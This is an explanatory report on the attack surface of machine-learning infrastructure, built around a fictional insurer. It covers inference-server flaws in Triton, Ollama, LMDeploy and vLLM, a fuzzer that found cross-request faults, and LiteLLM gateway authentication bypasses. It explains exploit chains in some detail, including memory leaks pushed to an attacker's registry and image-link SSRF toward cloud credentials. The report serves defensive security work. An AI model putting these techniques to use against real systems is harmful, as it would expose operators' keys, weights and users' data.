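# The attack surface of machine-learning infrastructure: API endpoints, training systems, management controllers, message queues and databases

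## The parts of a production machine-learning system that accept commands

A machine-learning model in production consists of its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and the software that loads them and answers requests. That software is surrounded by gateways, schedulers, queues, databases and the small management computers inside each server. Most of these are ordinary networked programs, and most take commands from other programs, such as commands to load a model, run a job or restart a machine. A control interface is any network or hardware interface through which a component accepts such commands. The system's attack surface is the set of points where an outsider, or an insider with limited rights, could make a component do something its owner did not intend.

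Most research on AI security has not focused on the parts of a system that accept commands. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) classified 120 studies of language models that companies offer as a service, and 44.2% of them dealt with the model's behaviour, such as whether a user's prompts can make it break its rules. The true share is probably higher, because the paper included only a sample of the large literature on behaviour.

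As an example, a fictional insurance company called Marrowby has one model gateway, one inference cluster, one training cluster, one model registry and one management network. Its staff use an assistant that answers questions about claims, and a separate model scores incoming claims for fraud.

### A request, from the user to the accelerator

When a claims handler at Marrowby types a question, the assistant retrieves a few policy documents from a vector database, which looks items up by the similarity of their numerical representations. It combines these documents with the question and its standing instructions to build a prompt. It then sends the prompt to the model gateway through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format in which programs send each other requests. The gateway is a proxy that checks the caller's key, enforces usage limits and forwards the request to Marrowby's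 own inference cluster or to an outside provider. It also stores the keys for outside providers.

The cluster runs an inference server, software that loads a model onto GPUs or other accelerators and answers requests to it. According to the *Architecture Overview* of vLLM, an open-source inference server, an API server process receives each request, splits the text into tokens (the word fragments that the model works with) and loads any images. It sends the result to an engine core process over ZeroMQ, a message queue that connects processes directly instead of through a central broker. The engine core decides which requests run next and sends the work to worker processes, one per GPU, which hold the weights and run the model's computations. A server with four GPUs runs six processes. A server with eight GPUs and four copies of a model runs 17, and any of its four API servers can send work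 to any of its four engine cores.

While the model generates text, the engine stores intermediate results for the text so far in a key-value cache, so it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. Several tenants (customers or teams whose work shares the machines) may use the same cache. Zhou and colleagues list attacks that use the cache's response time to infer another tenant's prompt.

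Larger installations spread these steps over many machines. In Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for serving models across a cluster, a router picks one worker to process the prompt and another to write the answer, and the cache moves directly between their GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture*, workers find each other by registering their addresses in a discovery store, which outside Kubernetes is by default a small database called etcd. A false entry in that store could in principle send prompts to the wrong machine.

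The answer returns through the gateway. At Marrowby, the gateway writes the prompt and the answer to a log database, which after a few months holds most of what the staff have asked.

### A training run, from notebook to registry

When a data scientist at Marrowby retrains the fraud model, she starts in a notebook, a web page where she writes code and runs it on a server. The notebook submits the training program to a job scheduler (Ray and Slurm are common ones), which accepts programs and runs them on a cluster. The training processes read past claims from a data store, exchange partial results across machines and save checkpoints (copies of the weights so far) to object storage. An experiment tracker records the settings and scores of each run. She adds the best version to the model registry, the store that supplies approved versions to production, and the inference cluster loads it from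 there.

An attacker who gets into one component can use it to reach the next. *Becoming the trainer*, by Hawkins, describes simulated attacks that he and his colleagues at IBM's X-Force Red carried out for clients. In one, the attacker used a data scientist's stolen login to open a notebook, found the tracking server's password there in plain text, and used it to reach the finished models. In another, the attacker changed a script in the code repository and waited for the training environment to fetch and run it. The machine that ran it also held credentials for other systems. These attacks relied on valid credentials, so they are evidence of how far an attacker can get with one login, but not much evidence of how often attackers obtain one.

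### Data, control and management planes

Network engineers sort the functions of a network into planes. Haleplidis, Pentikousis and colleagues (2015), in *Software-Defined Networking (SDN)*, distinguish a forwarding or data plane, which handles packets, a control plane, which instructs devices how to handle them, and a management plane, which monitors, configures and maintains the devices. The division carries over to machine learning with small changes:

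- The data plane carries users' requests and, on the training side, the examples and checkpoints.
- The control plane schedules and configures software. It starts jobs, registers workers and selects the model version that goes live.
- The management plane operates the hardware itself.

NVIDIA's engineers use "plane" more narrowly in Dynamo, where the request, discovery and event planes are all parts of one serving system. In the broader scheme, Dynamo's requests belong to the data plane and its discovery traffic to the control plane.

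The management plane is the least familiar of the three. Its main component is the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on a server's motherboard that controls power, console, boot media and firmware. Administrators command it over a network, through an older protocol called IPMI or a newer one called Redfish. *Network Fabrics* describes NVIDIA's reference design for a SuperPOD cluster of up to 576 servers. In that design, BMCs, switches and power units sit on an "out-of-band" network, while schedulers and user logins use a separate "in-band" network. NVIDIA says ordinary users never need direct access to the out-of-band ports. But both networks share the same physical Ethernet, divided by software, and the customer's own network receives routes to both. The customer's filter settings therefore determine whether an office computer can reach a BMC. At Marrowby,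 only one administrator's workstation is supposed to have a route to the management network.

The table assigns each component to a plane by its main job.

| Component | Plane | What it accepts | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model gateway | Data | Prompts; changes to routes and keys | Inference cluster, outside providers and their keys, logs |
| Inference server | Data | Prompts, links to media, some operating commands | Weights, prompts, other internal addresses |
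| Worker processes and their message queues | Data | Messages from other processes, often without a login | Weights, cache, the other workers |
| Vector database | Data | Searches and new documents | Company documents, and the prompts that include them |
| Cache and log database | Data | Reads and writes | Users' prompts and the answers |
| Object storage and data store | Data | File uploads and downloads | Training data, checkpoints, finished weights |
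| Notebook server | Control | Code to run | Saved credentials, job scheduler, training data |
| Job scheduler | Control | Programs to run | Every machine in the training cluster |
| Container orchestrator, such as Kubernetes | Control | Descriptions of services to start | The machines and credentials of those services |
| Discovery store | Control | Addresses of workers | The route that each request takes |
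| Experiment tracker | Control | Records and files from training runs | Model files and the storage behind them |
| Model registry | Control | New versions and approvals | The inference cluster, which loads what the registry lists |
| BMC | Management | Power, boot, console and firmware commands | The whole server, beneath its operating system |

Some components accept commands alongside ordinary requests. vLLM's web server, for example, takes both prompts and commands to pause the service or change its scale. vLLM's *Security* warns that the optional API key does not protect those commands.

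### What an attacker may want

An intruder at one of these points may want weights, training data, prompts, credentials, computing time, or an unnoticed change to a model. Zhou and colleagues give a similar list of assets, which adds the developer's own instructions and application logic but omits credentials. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) include credentials alongside datasets and models in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*. Credentials belong on the list because intruders use them to get from one of the points in the table to another.

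An attacker who copies a model's weights has the model. Copying a large model means moving a lot of data, since one with 405 billion parameters takes up roughly 810 gigabytes. In an example from vLLM's developers, 16 GPUs load about 50 gigabytes each. An intruder in a single worker process would find only a slice of the weights in GPU memory, but the worker needs to read from the complete files in object storage to load that slice. Marrowby's fraud model is also worth stealing because a thief can study a private copy to craft inputs that get past the real one, a risk Hawkins points out for security models in general.

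Training data and prompts matter because of what people have put into them, in this case medical details and accident reports. Computing time has a market price. *Securing the AI Agent*, a 2026 paper on testing such systems by simulated attack, lists the use of expensive GPUs and the theft or poisoning of models among the gains from an inference server without a login. A poisoned fraud model might approve every claim that mentions a certain repair shop. Nothing would be missing and no service would stop, so Marrowby might not notice for a long time.

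### Trust boundaries and the trusted network

A trust boundary separates parties that have no reason to trust each other, and software should check who is making each request that crosses it and what they are asking for. Zhou and colleagues describe five trust boundaries in a hosted model service. Four separate the client from the interface, tenants from one another, the customer from the provider, and the provider from its suppliers. The fifth is within the prompt, which mixes the developer's instructions with the user's words and third-party documents. None of the five separates the provider's own components, such as a scheduler and the machines it commands.

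Many machine-learning tools accept commands from anyone who can reach their ports, because their developers assumed that the internal network is trusted. PyTorch, a widely used library for building and training models, states this assumption in its *SECURITY.md*. Its features for spreading work over several machines accept connections from anywhere, send messages unencrypted and run the work they receive without checks. vLLM builds on those features, and its maintainers call all traffic between the machines of a multi-machine deployment insecure by default. They add that one PyTorch component listens on every network interface unless someone prevents it, even when vLLM runs on a single machine.

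PyTorch's maintainers say they built it this way for performance. Ray works this way because its purpose is to run whatever code a developer submits. Ray's *Security* states that the software does not differentiate between a tuning experiment and the installation of a rootkit (malware that hides in the operating system). A login can establish who submitted a job but not whether the job is harmless. Ray has offered login by token since version 2.52.0, but its developers still tell operators to keep clusters on an isolated network. They also tell operators to use separate clusters for workloads that need isolation from each other, because Ray does not enforce isolation between jobs.

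All of this leaves protection to the operator. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) argues that the many AI services open to the internet are a predictable result of this, not simply of carelessness. Its example is Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Ollama accepts only local connections by default, but the documented setup for several users opens it to the whole network.

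The assumption can also fail on a network with no opening to the internet. For example, if Marrowby's office network can reach the training cluster and the scheduler requires no login, malware on an office laptop can submit jobs just as the data scientist does.

### The vocabulary of vulnerability reports

The laptop example is a case of **remote code execution (RCE)**, an attacker's ability to run programs of their choice on a machine over the network. RCE usually results from a bug. Here the scheduler works as designed, but the outcome for Marrowby is the same.

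**Server-side request forgery (SSRF)** means tricking a server into sending requests to addresses that the attacker cannot reach directly. Marrowby's assistant accepts links to photographs of damage, and the inference server fetches them. An attacker could supply the model registry's internal address instead, and the request would come from a machine inside the network. vLLM's maintainers recommend restricting such links to a list of permitted domains. They also suggest disabling redirects, because a permitted site could redirect the server to a forbidden one.

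**Deserialization** turns received bytes back into program objects. With some formats, including Python's pickle, this step can run code chosen by the sender. Hawkins demonstrates this by adding a command to a model file and putting the file back in storage. The command runs when someone deploys the model.

These types of flaw are old. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examines 295 security advisories on GitHub, the code-hosting site, about software for language models. Code injection, in which a program runs an attacker's text as code, was the most common weakness, with 24 occurrences. Command injection, the same fault with operating-system commands, and unsafe deserialization had 22 each. None of the implementation weaknesses was unique to language models. The count probably misses many interfaces that are open by design, because advisories cover only what someone has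 reported as a flaw.

A **CVE** (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number is the public identifier of a known vulnerability. Marrowby's administrators can use it to match a vendor's warning to their own scan results.

OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, lists a flaw in an older version of vLLM's multi-machine mode under the title *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration*. The flaw scores 8.0 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (**CVSS**), which rates severity from 0 to 10. The score assumes that the attacker is already on a neighbouring network and has a low level of access. An otherwise identical flaw that could be attacked from anywhere on the internet would score 8.8. The maintainers decided not to fix the flaw because the repair was invasive and the affected engine was already off by default. They advised anyone still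 using the engine to keep it on a secure network, which again assumes that the network can be trusted.

A CVSS score does not show whether anyone has exploited a flaw. The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (**KEV**) catalogue, kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists flaws that are known to have been exploited. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, an entry needs a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy, such as an update from the vendor.

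On June 10, 2026, CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to prioritize patches by risk. The order uses four factors, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”* (2026): whether the flaw has a KEV listing, whether the affected system faces the internet, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control they gain. Agencies have three days to fix a flaw that rates worst on all four. The order does not bind a private insurer, but if Marrowby followed it, a flaw in an internet-facing gateway would come well ahead of the same flaw in the job scheduler. CISA reasons that intruders inside a network mostly use valid credentials and exploitable configurations, for which it recommends hardened settings, network segmentation and stronger logins. A scheduler that accepts jobs without a login is one such configuration, and it may never appear on a list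 of patches.

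## Inference servers and their API endpoints

Every question from Marrowby's claims handlers goes to an inference server. The server holds the model's weights and processes many people's prompts at once. Several popular inference servers also accept commands to load, build or export models. The faults that researchers published in 2025 and 2026 range from a careless error message to valid requests that do harm only in combination.

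### What an inference server does

An inference server first loads a model. Triton, NVIDIA's open-source inference server, can load models from many frameworks. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* explains that Triton passes each request to a backend, a module that runs models from one framework. Some servers also load LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust a base model for one task or customer. Marrowby could serve motor and home claims with one base model and an adapter for each.

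A GPU that answers one request at a time is mostly idle, so the server groups requests into a batch and computes the next token for all of them together. The server's scheduler selects which requests join the batch and what to drop from the key-value cache when memory runs short. vLLM divides this cache into blocks of 16 tokens, according to PyTorch. Requests that begin with the same text can share cached results. Marrowby's prompts all begin with the same standing instructions, so the server needs to process that part only once.

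Cached blocks can also move between machines, as in Dynamo. *Disaggregated Serving for Hybrid SSM Models in vLLM* (Lucchesi and Hu, 2026) describes a similar setup.

All of this saves computing time, but it also makes different users' requests share memory, batches and processor time, with only the server's own code keeping them apart.

### Ordinary and administrative endpoints

An endpoint is an address in an API that accepts one kind of request. Ordinary endpoints take a prompt and return an answer, while administrative endpoints change what the server runs or how it runs. Ollama has administrative endpoints for uploading a model file, creating a model from it and pushing the model to a registry. LMDeploy, a server from Shanghai AI Laboratory, has endpoints for managing the links between machines in a cluster.

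The distinction between user and administrative functions is not always clear. In Triton, a client can register a region of shared memory, which is memory that two programs on one machine can both use. The client puts a large input there and sends Triton only the region's name, which avoids copying the data over the network. Wiz describes this as a feature for users, but it is safer to treat registration as administrative because it changes which memory the server reads and writes.

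Marrowby's claims handlers need only the ordinary endpoints. But a server often offers ordinary and administrative endpoints at the same network address, as vLLM does, and the administrative ones often lack a login. Ollama's create and push endpoints require no login, according to the CVE record in the GCVE vulnerability database (2026). LMDeploy's cluster endpoints required none by default in the versions that Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) covers. An operator who wants to separate the two kinds has to do so outside the server, for example with a gateway that forwards only ordinary requests.

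### A chain of small leaks in Triton

In May 2025 Wiz, a cloud security company, reported three flaws in Triton to NVIDIA (CVE-2025-23319, CVE-2025-23320 and CVE-2025-23334). Together they could let an attacker without a login take over the server.

The flaws were in the backend that runs models written in Python. Several other backends depend on it, so it may be active even if the operator chose a different one. The Python backend consists of a core that receives requests and a separate process that loads the model and runs its code. The two exchange data through a shared memory region with a long, unique name, and this design is safe only as long as outsiders don't know the name.

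Wiz found that an oversized request could make Triton's backend fail and return an error message containing the full name of the backend's private shared-memory region. The attacker could then register that name through the shared-memory feature, because Triton did not check whether the region belonged to the client or the server. After that, the attacker could send inference requests that took their input from the region or wrote their output into it.

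This memory also holds the backend's control data, including pointers (addresses of other places in memory) and messages between the two processes. According to Wiz, an attacker could achieve remote code execution by corrupting the pointers, so that the backend reads or writes memory elsewhere, or by forging the messages. Wiz withheld the details of both methods, so there is less public evidence for this last step than for the leak and the missing check.

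The attacker needs only a network route to Triton. A takeover would expose the weights and the data passing through the server, and let the attacker change the model's answers. If Marrowby ran its fraud model on Triton, an intruder could copy the model or use it to approve claims.

SecurityWeek reported that two of the flaws were rated high severity and that CVE-2025-23334 was rated medium, since by itself it only discloses information. An administrator patching in order of severity might have left that one until last, although it was part of a path to full control. However, NVIDIA fixed all three in one update, version 25.07, released on August 4, 2025. Wiz told operators to update both the server and the Python backend. Dataconomy's *Wiz finds exploit chain in Nvidia AI inference software* (2025) reported that a Wiz researcher knew of no real attacks at that time.

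Wiz did not describe what NVIDIA changed in the code. Removing the name from the error message would have broken this chain. Checking who owns a region before registering it is a more durable fix, because the name might leak another way.

### An over-read in Ollama's model loader

Ollama can build a model from a file that a user uploads, usually in GGUF format. A GGUF file stores the weights as tensors (arrays of numbers) and declares each tensor's dimensions. While building the model, Ollama can quantize the weights, which means converting them to a different precision. It multiplies the declared dimensions to work out how many numbers to read.

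Before version 0.17.1, Ollama did not check that a model file contained as much data as it declared (CVE-2026-7482). If a file declared far more numbers than it contained, the server kept reading past the end of the data into whatever came next in its memory, then wrote everything it had read into a new model file.

Ollama is written in Go, a language that normally stops a program before it reads outside its data. Go's "unsafe" package lets programmers bypass that protection. Cyera, the security company that found the flaw, traces it in *Bleeding Llama* (2026) to the one place where Ollama uses that package.

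An inference server's memory can hold sensitive data. To demonstrate the flaw in Ollama, Cyera's researchers had three users chat with a model while an attacker uploaded a crafted file. The leaked data contained users' prompts, other models' system prompts and the server's environment variables, where operators often put API keys. If programmers connect a coding agent to Ollama, the contents of their files also pass through this memory. Cyera says that an attacker can extract all of the server's memory, but the CVE record lists only what the leaked memory "may include". Leaked weights matter less, since many Ollama users run published models that anyone can download.

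The over-read alone leaves the stolen data on the victim's disk, so the attacker uses the push endpoint to retrieve it. This endpoint publishes models to a registry, but it let the caller choose the registry. An attacker could therefore have the server upload the new model, with the leaked memory inside it, to their own machine. The whole attack takes three requests and requires no login.

Sources disagree about who can make those requests. Cyera reports that Ollama listens on all network interfaces by default, and estimates that about 300,000 Ollama servers are open to the internet. According to the CVE record, Ollama accepts only local connections by default, but operators commonly change the setting. Hammouchi and Lenzini agree with the record. Either way, a shared office-wide installation has to accept connections from other machines.

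The fix compares each tensor's declared position and size with the size of the file, and checks the length again before the conversion. It addresses the over-read but does not add the missing login. For operators who cannot update yet, GCVE lists three workarounds: accepting connections only from a trusted network, putting a proxy with a login in front of the create and push endpoints, and restricting the server's outgoing traffic. The last would block the upload even if the over-read succeeded.

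Ollama's fix was public for about two months before the flaw had a CVE number that administrators could look for in their scans. Cyera reported the flaw on February 2, 2026. On February 25 Ollama's developers shared a fix and asked Cyera to request the number itself. MITRE, which runs the CVE programme, had not resolved the request by late April, so Cyera turned to Echo, which can also assign numbers. The record came out in early May. Cyera had warned Ollama that users would not treat the update as urgent if nobody labelled it as a security fix.

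Other local inference software has had similar trouble with disclosure. In *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, Tokarev and Itach (2026) report ten flaws that Cyera found in llama.cpp, a popular engine for running models locally. They could not complete the disclosure process with the project's maintainers, and five of the ten flaws were still unpatched when they checked on June 1.

### Fetching pictures in LMDeploy

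Vision-language models accept pictures as well as text, and LMDeploy lets users supply a picture as a web link. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-33626*, versions before 0.12.3 fetched any address in such a link without checking whether it was internal or private. This flaw allows server-side request forgery, which is also a risk for Marrowby with its links to photographs of damage.

The attacker needs only to send a chat request containing an image link to a server that runs a vision model. Blocking administrative endpoints at a gateway would not help, because the attack does not use them. On a rented cloud machine, the most valuable target is the metadata service, an internal address that gives the machine temporary credentials for the cloud account. Sysdig, a cloud security company, points out that GPU machines often have broad permissions, which cover stored models and training data. An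 attacker who obtained the credentials through an image link could therefore reach the model weights.

That last step may not work, because the server expects an image and the credentials are text. Sysdig does not demonstrate how they would get back to the attacker. An attacker can more easily find out which internal services exist, because the server's errors reveal whether a port is open.

Shortly after the flaw became public, Sysdig set up a honeypot (a decoy server that records attacks) running a vulnerable version of LMDeploy. The first attempt to exploit the flaw came at 03:35 UTC on April 22, 2026, 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory appeared on GitHub's main advisory page. Nobody had published exploit code by then, but the advisory named the affected file, the parameter and the missing check.

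The figure of 12 and a half hours would be about three and a half days if counted from April 18, when LMDeploy's maintainers posted the advisory in their own repository. Sysdig leaves that date out because GitHub has no simple way to search repository-level advisories, but an attacker watching LMDeploy in particular would have had the longer period to prepare. Sysdig also argues that language models can now turn such a detailed advisory into a working attack. That is plausible, but the recorded session does not show whether this attacker used a language model.

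The session consisted of ten requests over eight minutes. The attacker tried the metadata service and the port of Redis, a database that many inference servers use as a cache. The attacker then sent a link to an outside address to test whether the server could reach the internet, read the server's list of endpoints, and sent a request to a cluster endpoint that disconnects one machine from another. The request did not name a machine, so the attacker was probably testing whether the endpoint would answer. In a real cluster, someone who knew or guessed a machine's identifier could cut the link between the machine that processes prompts and the one that writes answers. That link is a ZeroMQ socket, a type that has had its own flaws. Finally, the attacker went back to picture links and tried three more ports on the server.

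This single session against one decoy is good evidence that an attack can come within hours of an advisory, even for software with a fairly small following, but it does not show how many real servers were attacked. CISA's KEV catalogue did not list the flaw when Sysdig published its report on April 22.

Version 0.12.3 checks each address before fetching it, and Sysdig confirms that the check blocks the internal ports that the attacker tried. Sysdig does not mention any new login for the cluster endpoints. Operators on Amazon's cloud can also require the newer version of the metadata service, which gives out credentials only to callers that first obtain a session token, and a plain fetch of a link cannot obtain one. Sysdig considers this requirement the most cost-effective protection against this kind of flaw.

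### Valid requests that interfere with each other

In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for faults that appear only when several valid requests overlap. They assume the attacker is an ordinary API customer who controls the content, settings and timing of their own requests but cannot pick a victim or see the server's internal state.

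The researchers, most of them at the University of Maryland, built a fuzzer called GRIEF. A fuzzer tests software by generating large numbers of varied inputs and checking for failures. GRIEF varies a whole schedule of events, in which several clients send requests, cancel them or disconnect at set times, whereas most fuzzers vary one input at a time, such as a file or a prompt. It shifts the times, adds and removes events, and splices parts of different schedules together. It monitors response times, memory use and cache activity, and keeps the schedules that strain the server. One type of splice joins a stretch of requests that fills the cache to a stretch of heavy load, because this combination makes errors in reusing cached data more likely.

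The hard part is to tell a fault from noise, since the same prompt can give different answers for harmless reasons. GRIEF replays each suspicious schedule with random sampling turned off and finds the first token that differs from the original run. It then calculates

Δ = L(replayed token) − L(original token),

where L is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave each token in the replay. If the original token is still among the likeliest candidates and Δ is below a small tolerance, the two tokens were nearly tied, and GRIEF dismisses the case. A larger gap counts as evidence of a real fault. GRIEF can also follow individual cache blocks where the server reports them, and it files an anomaly there only if at least two thirds of the repeat runs reproduce it.

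The team ran GRIEF for eight hours each on vLLM and SGLang, another widely used open-source server. Their May 2026 paper reports 15 potential vulnerabilities, 10 confirmed by developers and two with CVE numbers. Of the 13 it breaks down by type, seven corrupt or mix up stored state, four cause severe slowdowns and two cause crashes. By July the total had risen to 16, with still 10 confirmed and four CVE numbers, according to Brachfeld (2026) on the university's news site.

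#### Wrong answers

Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of one cache fault in vLLM using school mathematics problems with known answers. They ran each problem ten times alone, ten times alongside a normal request and ten times alongside a request that triggered the fault. In one problem, a woman receives 24 baby outfits from a friend, twice as many at a party and 15 from her mother. When the problem ran alone, the model correctly answered 87. Alongside the triggering request, it answered 63 in all ten runs because it left out the first 24. The answer was fluent and the server reported no error, so a claims handler would probably blame the model.

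The attacker could not control the content of the wrong answer. Three unrelated trigger prompts produced identical corrupted output, so the fault does not seem to pass text from one user to another. Brachfeld reports that one user's private prompt sometimes appeared in another user's session, but the case that the paper measures does not support that.

This fault may not exist. OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026), last changed on October 28, marks it as disputed and reports that the proposed patch did not fix it. The record quotes a third party's explanation that vLLM groups requests differently depending on when they arrive. Different groupings can change the rounding, and a small rounding difference can change a token.

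The runs with a normal request count against rounding as the cause, because that request did not change the answers, and so does GRIEF's filter for near-ties. But the trigger may have caused requests to be grouped differently than the normal request did, and rounding explains an output that does not depend on the trigger's wording about as well as a corrupted cache does. vLLM has a setting that makes answers independent of how requests are grouped, so if the wrong answers persisted with it on, rounding could not be the cause.

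A different vLLM flaw is a clearer risk to other users' data. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-53923* (2026), vLLM could leave part of an output array unfilled, so that part still held old data from the GPU's memory. On a shared server, this could be data from someone else's request. The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.23.1rc0.

#### Stalled and crashed servers

The evidence for the slowdowns is stronger. In one test on vLLM, eight clients sent requests continuously, and the median wait for a first token was 12.1 milliseconds. A ninth client then repeated one unusual but permitted request for 47 minutes, one at a time. During that time, only 16 of the other clients' requests received a first token, after a median wait of 18.8 seconds. When the ninth client stopped, the median wait fell to 12.2 milliseconds.

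The server never crashed or reported an error. A trace of the operating system showed that the request added work for the CPU at every step. The operating system kept interrupting the loop that drives the engine for all users, and the GPU sat idle while the loop was paused. Better scheduling inside the engine would not have helped, because the scheduler cannot act during these pauses. Nor would a limit on simultaneous requests, since the attacker used only one at a time.

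GRIEF also found a crash in SGLang after about two minutes of testing. It happens when requests for the base model and for two adapters arrive close together while the cache is nearly full. The scheduler's list of active adapters then no longer matches the adapters that are loaded, and a consistency check shuts the server down. Each kind of request works by itself. The log shows normal responses until just before the crash, so an administrator would struggle to find the cause without a record of the exact timing.

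Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234* describes a related crash in vLLM's speculative decoding, a technique in which the server drafts several tokens with little compute and the full model then checks them. A crafted set of requests can make the checking step produce a token outside the model's vocabulary. The worker then crashes, and all clients lose service until it restarts.

Fixes for this kind of fault are less settled than the updates for Triton, Ollama and LMDeploy. OSV's *CVE-2026-9540* (2026) describes a denial-of-service flaw in vLLM, separate from the disputed cache fault, whose fix was still awaiting acceptance in July. It is probably another GRIEF finding, because the same account reported both flaws, as GCVE's record of the cache fault and CIRCL's *CVE-2026-9540 (GCVE-0-2026-9540)* show.

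### Web faults and model-serving faults

Most vulnerabilities in inference servers come from well-known kinds of mistakes, as in the GitHub advisories on language-model software. The way models are served makes some of these mistakes easier for attackers to reach and others more harmful.

| Case | Familiar fault | What model serving adds |
|---|---|---|
| Triton | An error message reveals an internal name, and the server accepts that name without checking its owner | Clients pass large arrays through shared memory for speed |
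| Ollama | A parser trusts the size that a file declares | The program that converts uploaded weights also holds users' prompts and can export models |
| LMDeploy | SSRF | Vision models give the server a reason to fetch links |
| vLLM and SGLang under overlapping requests | Timing errors and one user starving another of resources | Users share a cache, a batch and adapters |

Some faults in inference servers are unrelated to models. Debian's *CVE-2026-34756* describes a vLLM flaw in which a single request for an enormous number of answers makes the server run out of memory. The server fails while copying the request, before the request reaches the scheduler. Any web service that doesn't set an upper limit can fail this way.

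Triton and LMDeploy are close to this end of the range. A web developer with no knowledge of machine learning would recognise both mistakes, and the usual remedies are to check who owns a resource and to check an address before fetching it. Ollama is in between. A bounds check fixes the parser, but the damage was so great because the same process held a stranger's model file and other people's conversations.

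The overlapping-request faults depend most on how models are served. Databases and operating systems also have timing errors and noisy neighbours, but inference servers share much more between users to keep expensive GPUs busy. The usual tests send one request at a time or look only for crashes. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which more than 35% of bugs in inference engines had symptoms other than a crash.

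A login also protects less against these faults, because the attacker can be a paying customer or an employee. Marrowby's gateway can block a command that creates a model, but it has to let prompts through, and in the slowdown test a single client using permitted settings stalled the server for everyone else.

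## Model gateways and the provider keys they hold

Anyone who copies one of the provider keys stored in Marrowby's gateway can use Marrowby's account, at Marrowby's expense, until someone revokes the key. In 2026, a long series of flaws and three malicious releases put such keys at risk in LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway from BerriAI.

### Why organisations use a gateway

Model providers use different request formats, so a gateway gives applications one format and translates it for each provider. The LiteLLM gateway supports more than 100 models, according to its documentation, and automatically retries requests and switches to another deployment when one fails. Wiz's data show LiteLLM in about a third of cloud environments, according to *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026).

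A gateway also gives administrators control over spending and access. Without one, Marrowby's assistant, its notebooks and every later application would each need a copy of the provider's key. Only the gateway holds that key, and it issues each application a separate key of its own. An administrator can set a budget for the assistant, see how much each team spent, and cancel one application's key without affecting the others.

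The gateway has to hold every provider key and handle every prompt and answer. Its logs can collect keys too. In March 2026 LiteLLM reported a bug that wrote request headers, including API keys in plain text, to its spending logs and to traces that other monitoring systems could store. The bug occurred when an operator's own guardrail (a check on prompts or answers) returned the complete request.

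Many gateways also connect models to tools, such as a database search or access to a code repository, through programs called Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. LiteLLM can contact an MCP server over the network or start one on its own machine. It also runs Python code that administrators submit as guardrails. The process that holds the keys therefore routinely starts programs, which made several of the flaws much more harmful.

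### Faults in checking who is calling

An attacker needed only network access to the gateway to exploit CVE-2026-59822. According to Corgea, LiteLLM's MCP endpoint accepted two kinds of token in the same header: a LiteLLM key, and a token from an outside service such as GitHub, which LiteLLM was supposed to pass on to the tool server.

LiteLLM first checked whether the token was one of its own keys. If the check failed, LiteLLM treated the token as one for the tool server and let the request continue with an empty identity record. It did not check whether any tool server expected such a token, so an invented token also worked.

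The empty record named no user and carried no restrictions. An attacker could list the connected tools and use them, for example to query a database or read a code repository. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* calls this full MCP access, but Shriki, writing for the same company, explains that what an attacker could reach depended on the gateway's settings. LiteLLM lets operators open a tool server to all keys, and its documentation recommends this for low-risk tools such as internal knowledge bases. If Marrowby had shared its claims handbook this way, an outsider could have read it, but might not have been able to reach a claims database reserved for one team. GitLab's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026) lists tools and connected services among the things an attacker could gain access to, but doesn't mention provider keys.

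According to CyberExperts, version 1.84.0 passes on a token only if the tool server is set up for that kind of login, and refuses the request if it cannot identify which server the caller wants. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026) dates the public record to July 8. CISA added the flaw to its KEV catalogue on September 2.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-35030* (2026) describes a different fault, in an optional LiteLLM login method. To avoid checking the same token repeatedly, LiteLLM cached each user's identity under the first 20 characters of their token. But these tokens begin with a description of how the issuer signed them, so all tokens signed the same way share those characters. An attacker without an account could make up a token with the same first 20 characters as a cached user's token and gain that user's identity and permissions. Most installations were unaffected because this login method is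 off by default.

Attackers could enter some gateways without exploiting any such flaw. Of 3,074 public LiteLLM installations that Wiz tested, 9.6% accepted the default master key or required no login. Until a later fix, LiteLLM treated every caller as an administrator if the operator had not set up a login.

### A settings test that started programs

Exploiting CVE-2026-42271 required only a valid LiteLLM key, whatever the user's role. LiteLLM let users test an MCP server's settings before saving them. For a server that runs on the gateway's own machine, those settings name the program to run, and the test starts it. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* quotes the project's advisory as saying that the two test endpoints checked for a valid key but not the caller's role before starting whatever program the caller had named.

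The attacker gained remote code execution with the gateway's privileges, which gave them the stored provider keys and a route to connected systems. At Marrowby, anyone who found the claims assistant's key in a configuration file could have used it to take every other key.

Researchers at Horizon3.ai, a security company, then found a way to attack without the key. LiteLLM handles web requests with Starlette, a Python framework that did not properly validate the Host header, the part of a web request that names the site it is meant for. An attacker could use this flaw (CVE-2026-48710, nicknamed BadHost) to bypass the login. Together, the two flaws let anyone with a network route to the gateway run programs on it. An administrator who tracked only LiteLLM's own advisories could easily have missed the Starlette flaw.

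CISA added CVE-2026-42271 to the KEV catalogue in June 2026. At the time, nobody had published details of the attacks or confirmed that attackers were using both flaws. Wiz has since recorded attackers installing a cryptocurrency miner through a honeypot's test endpoints, and says that outside researchers have linked the Qilin ransomware group to the full chain.

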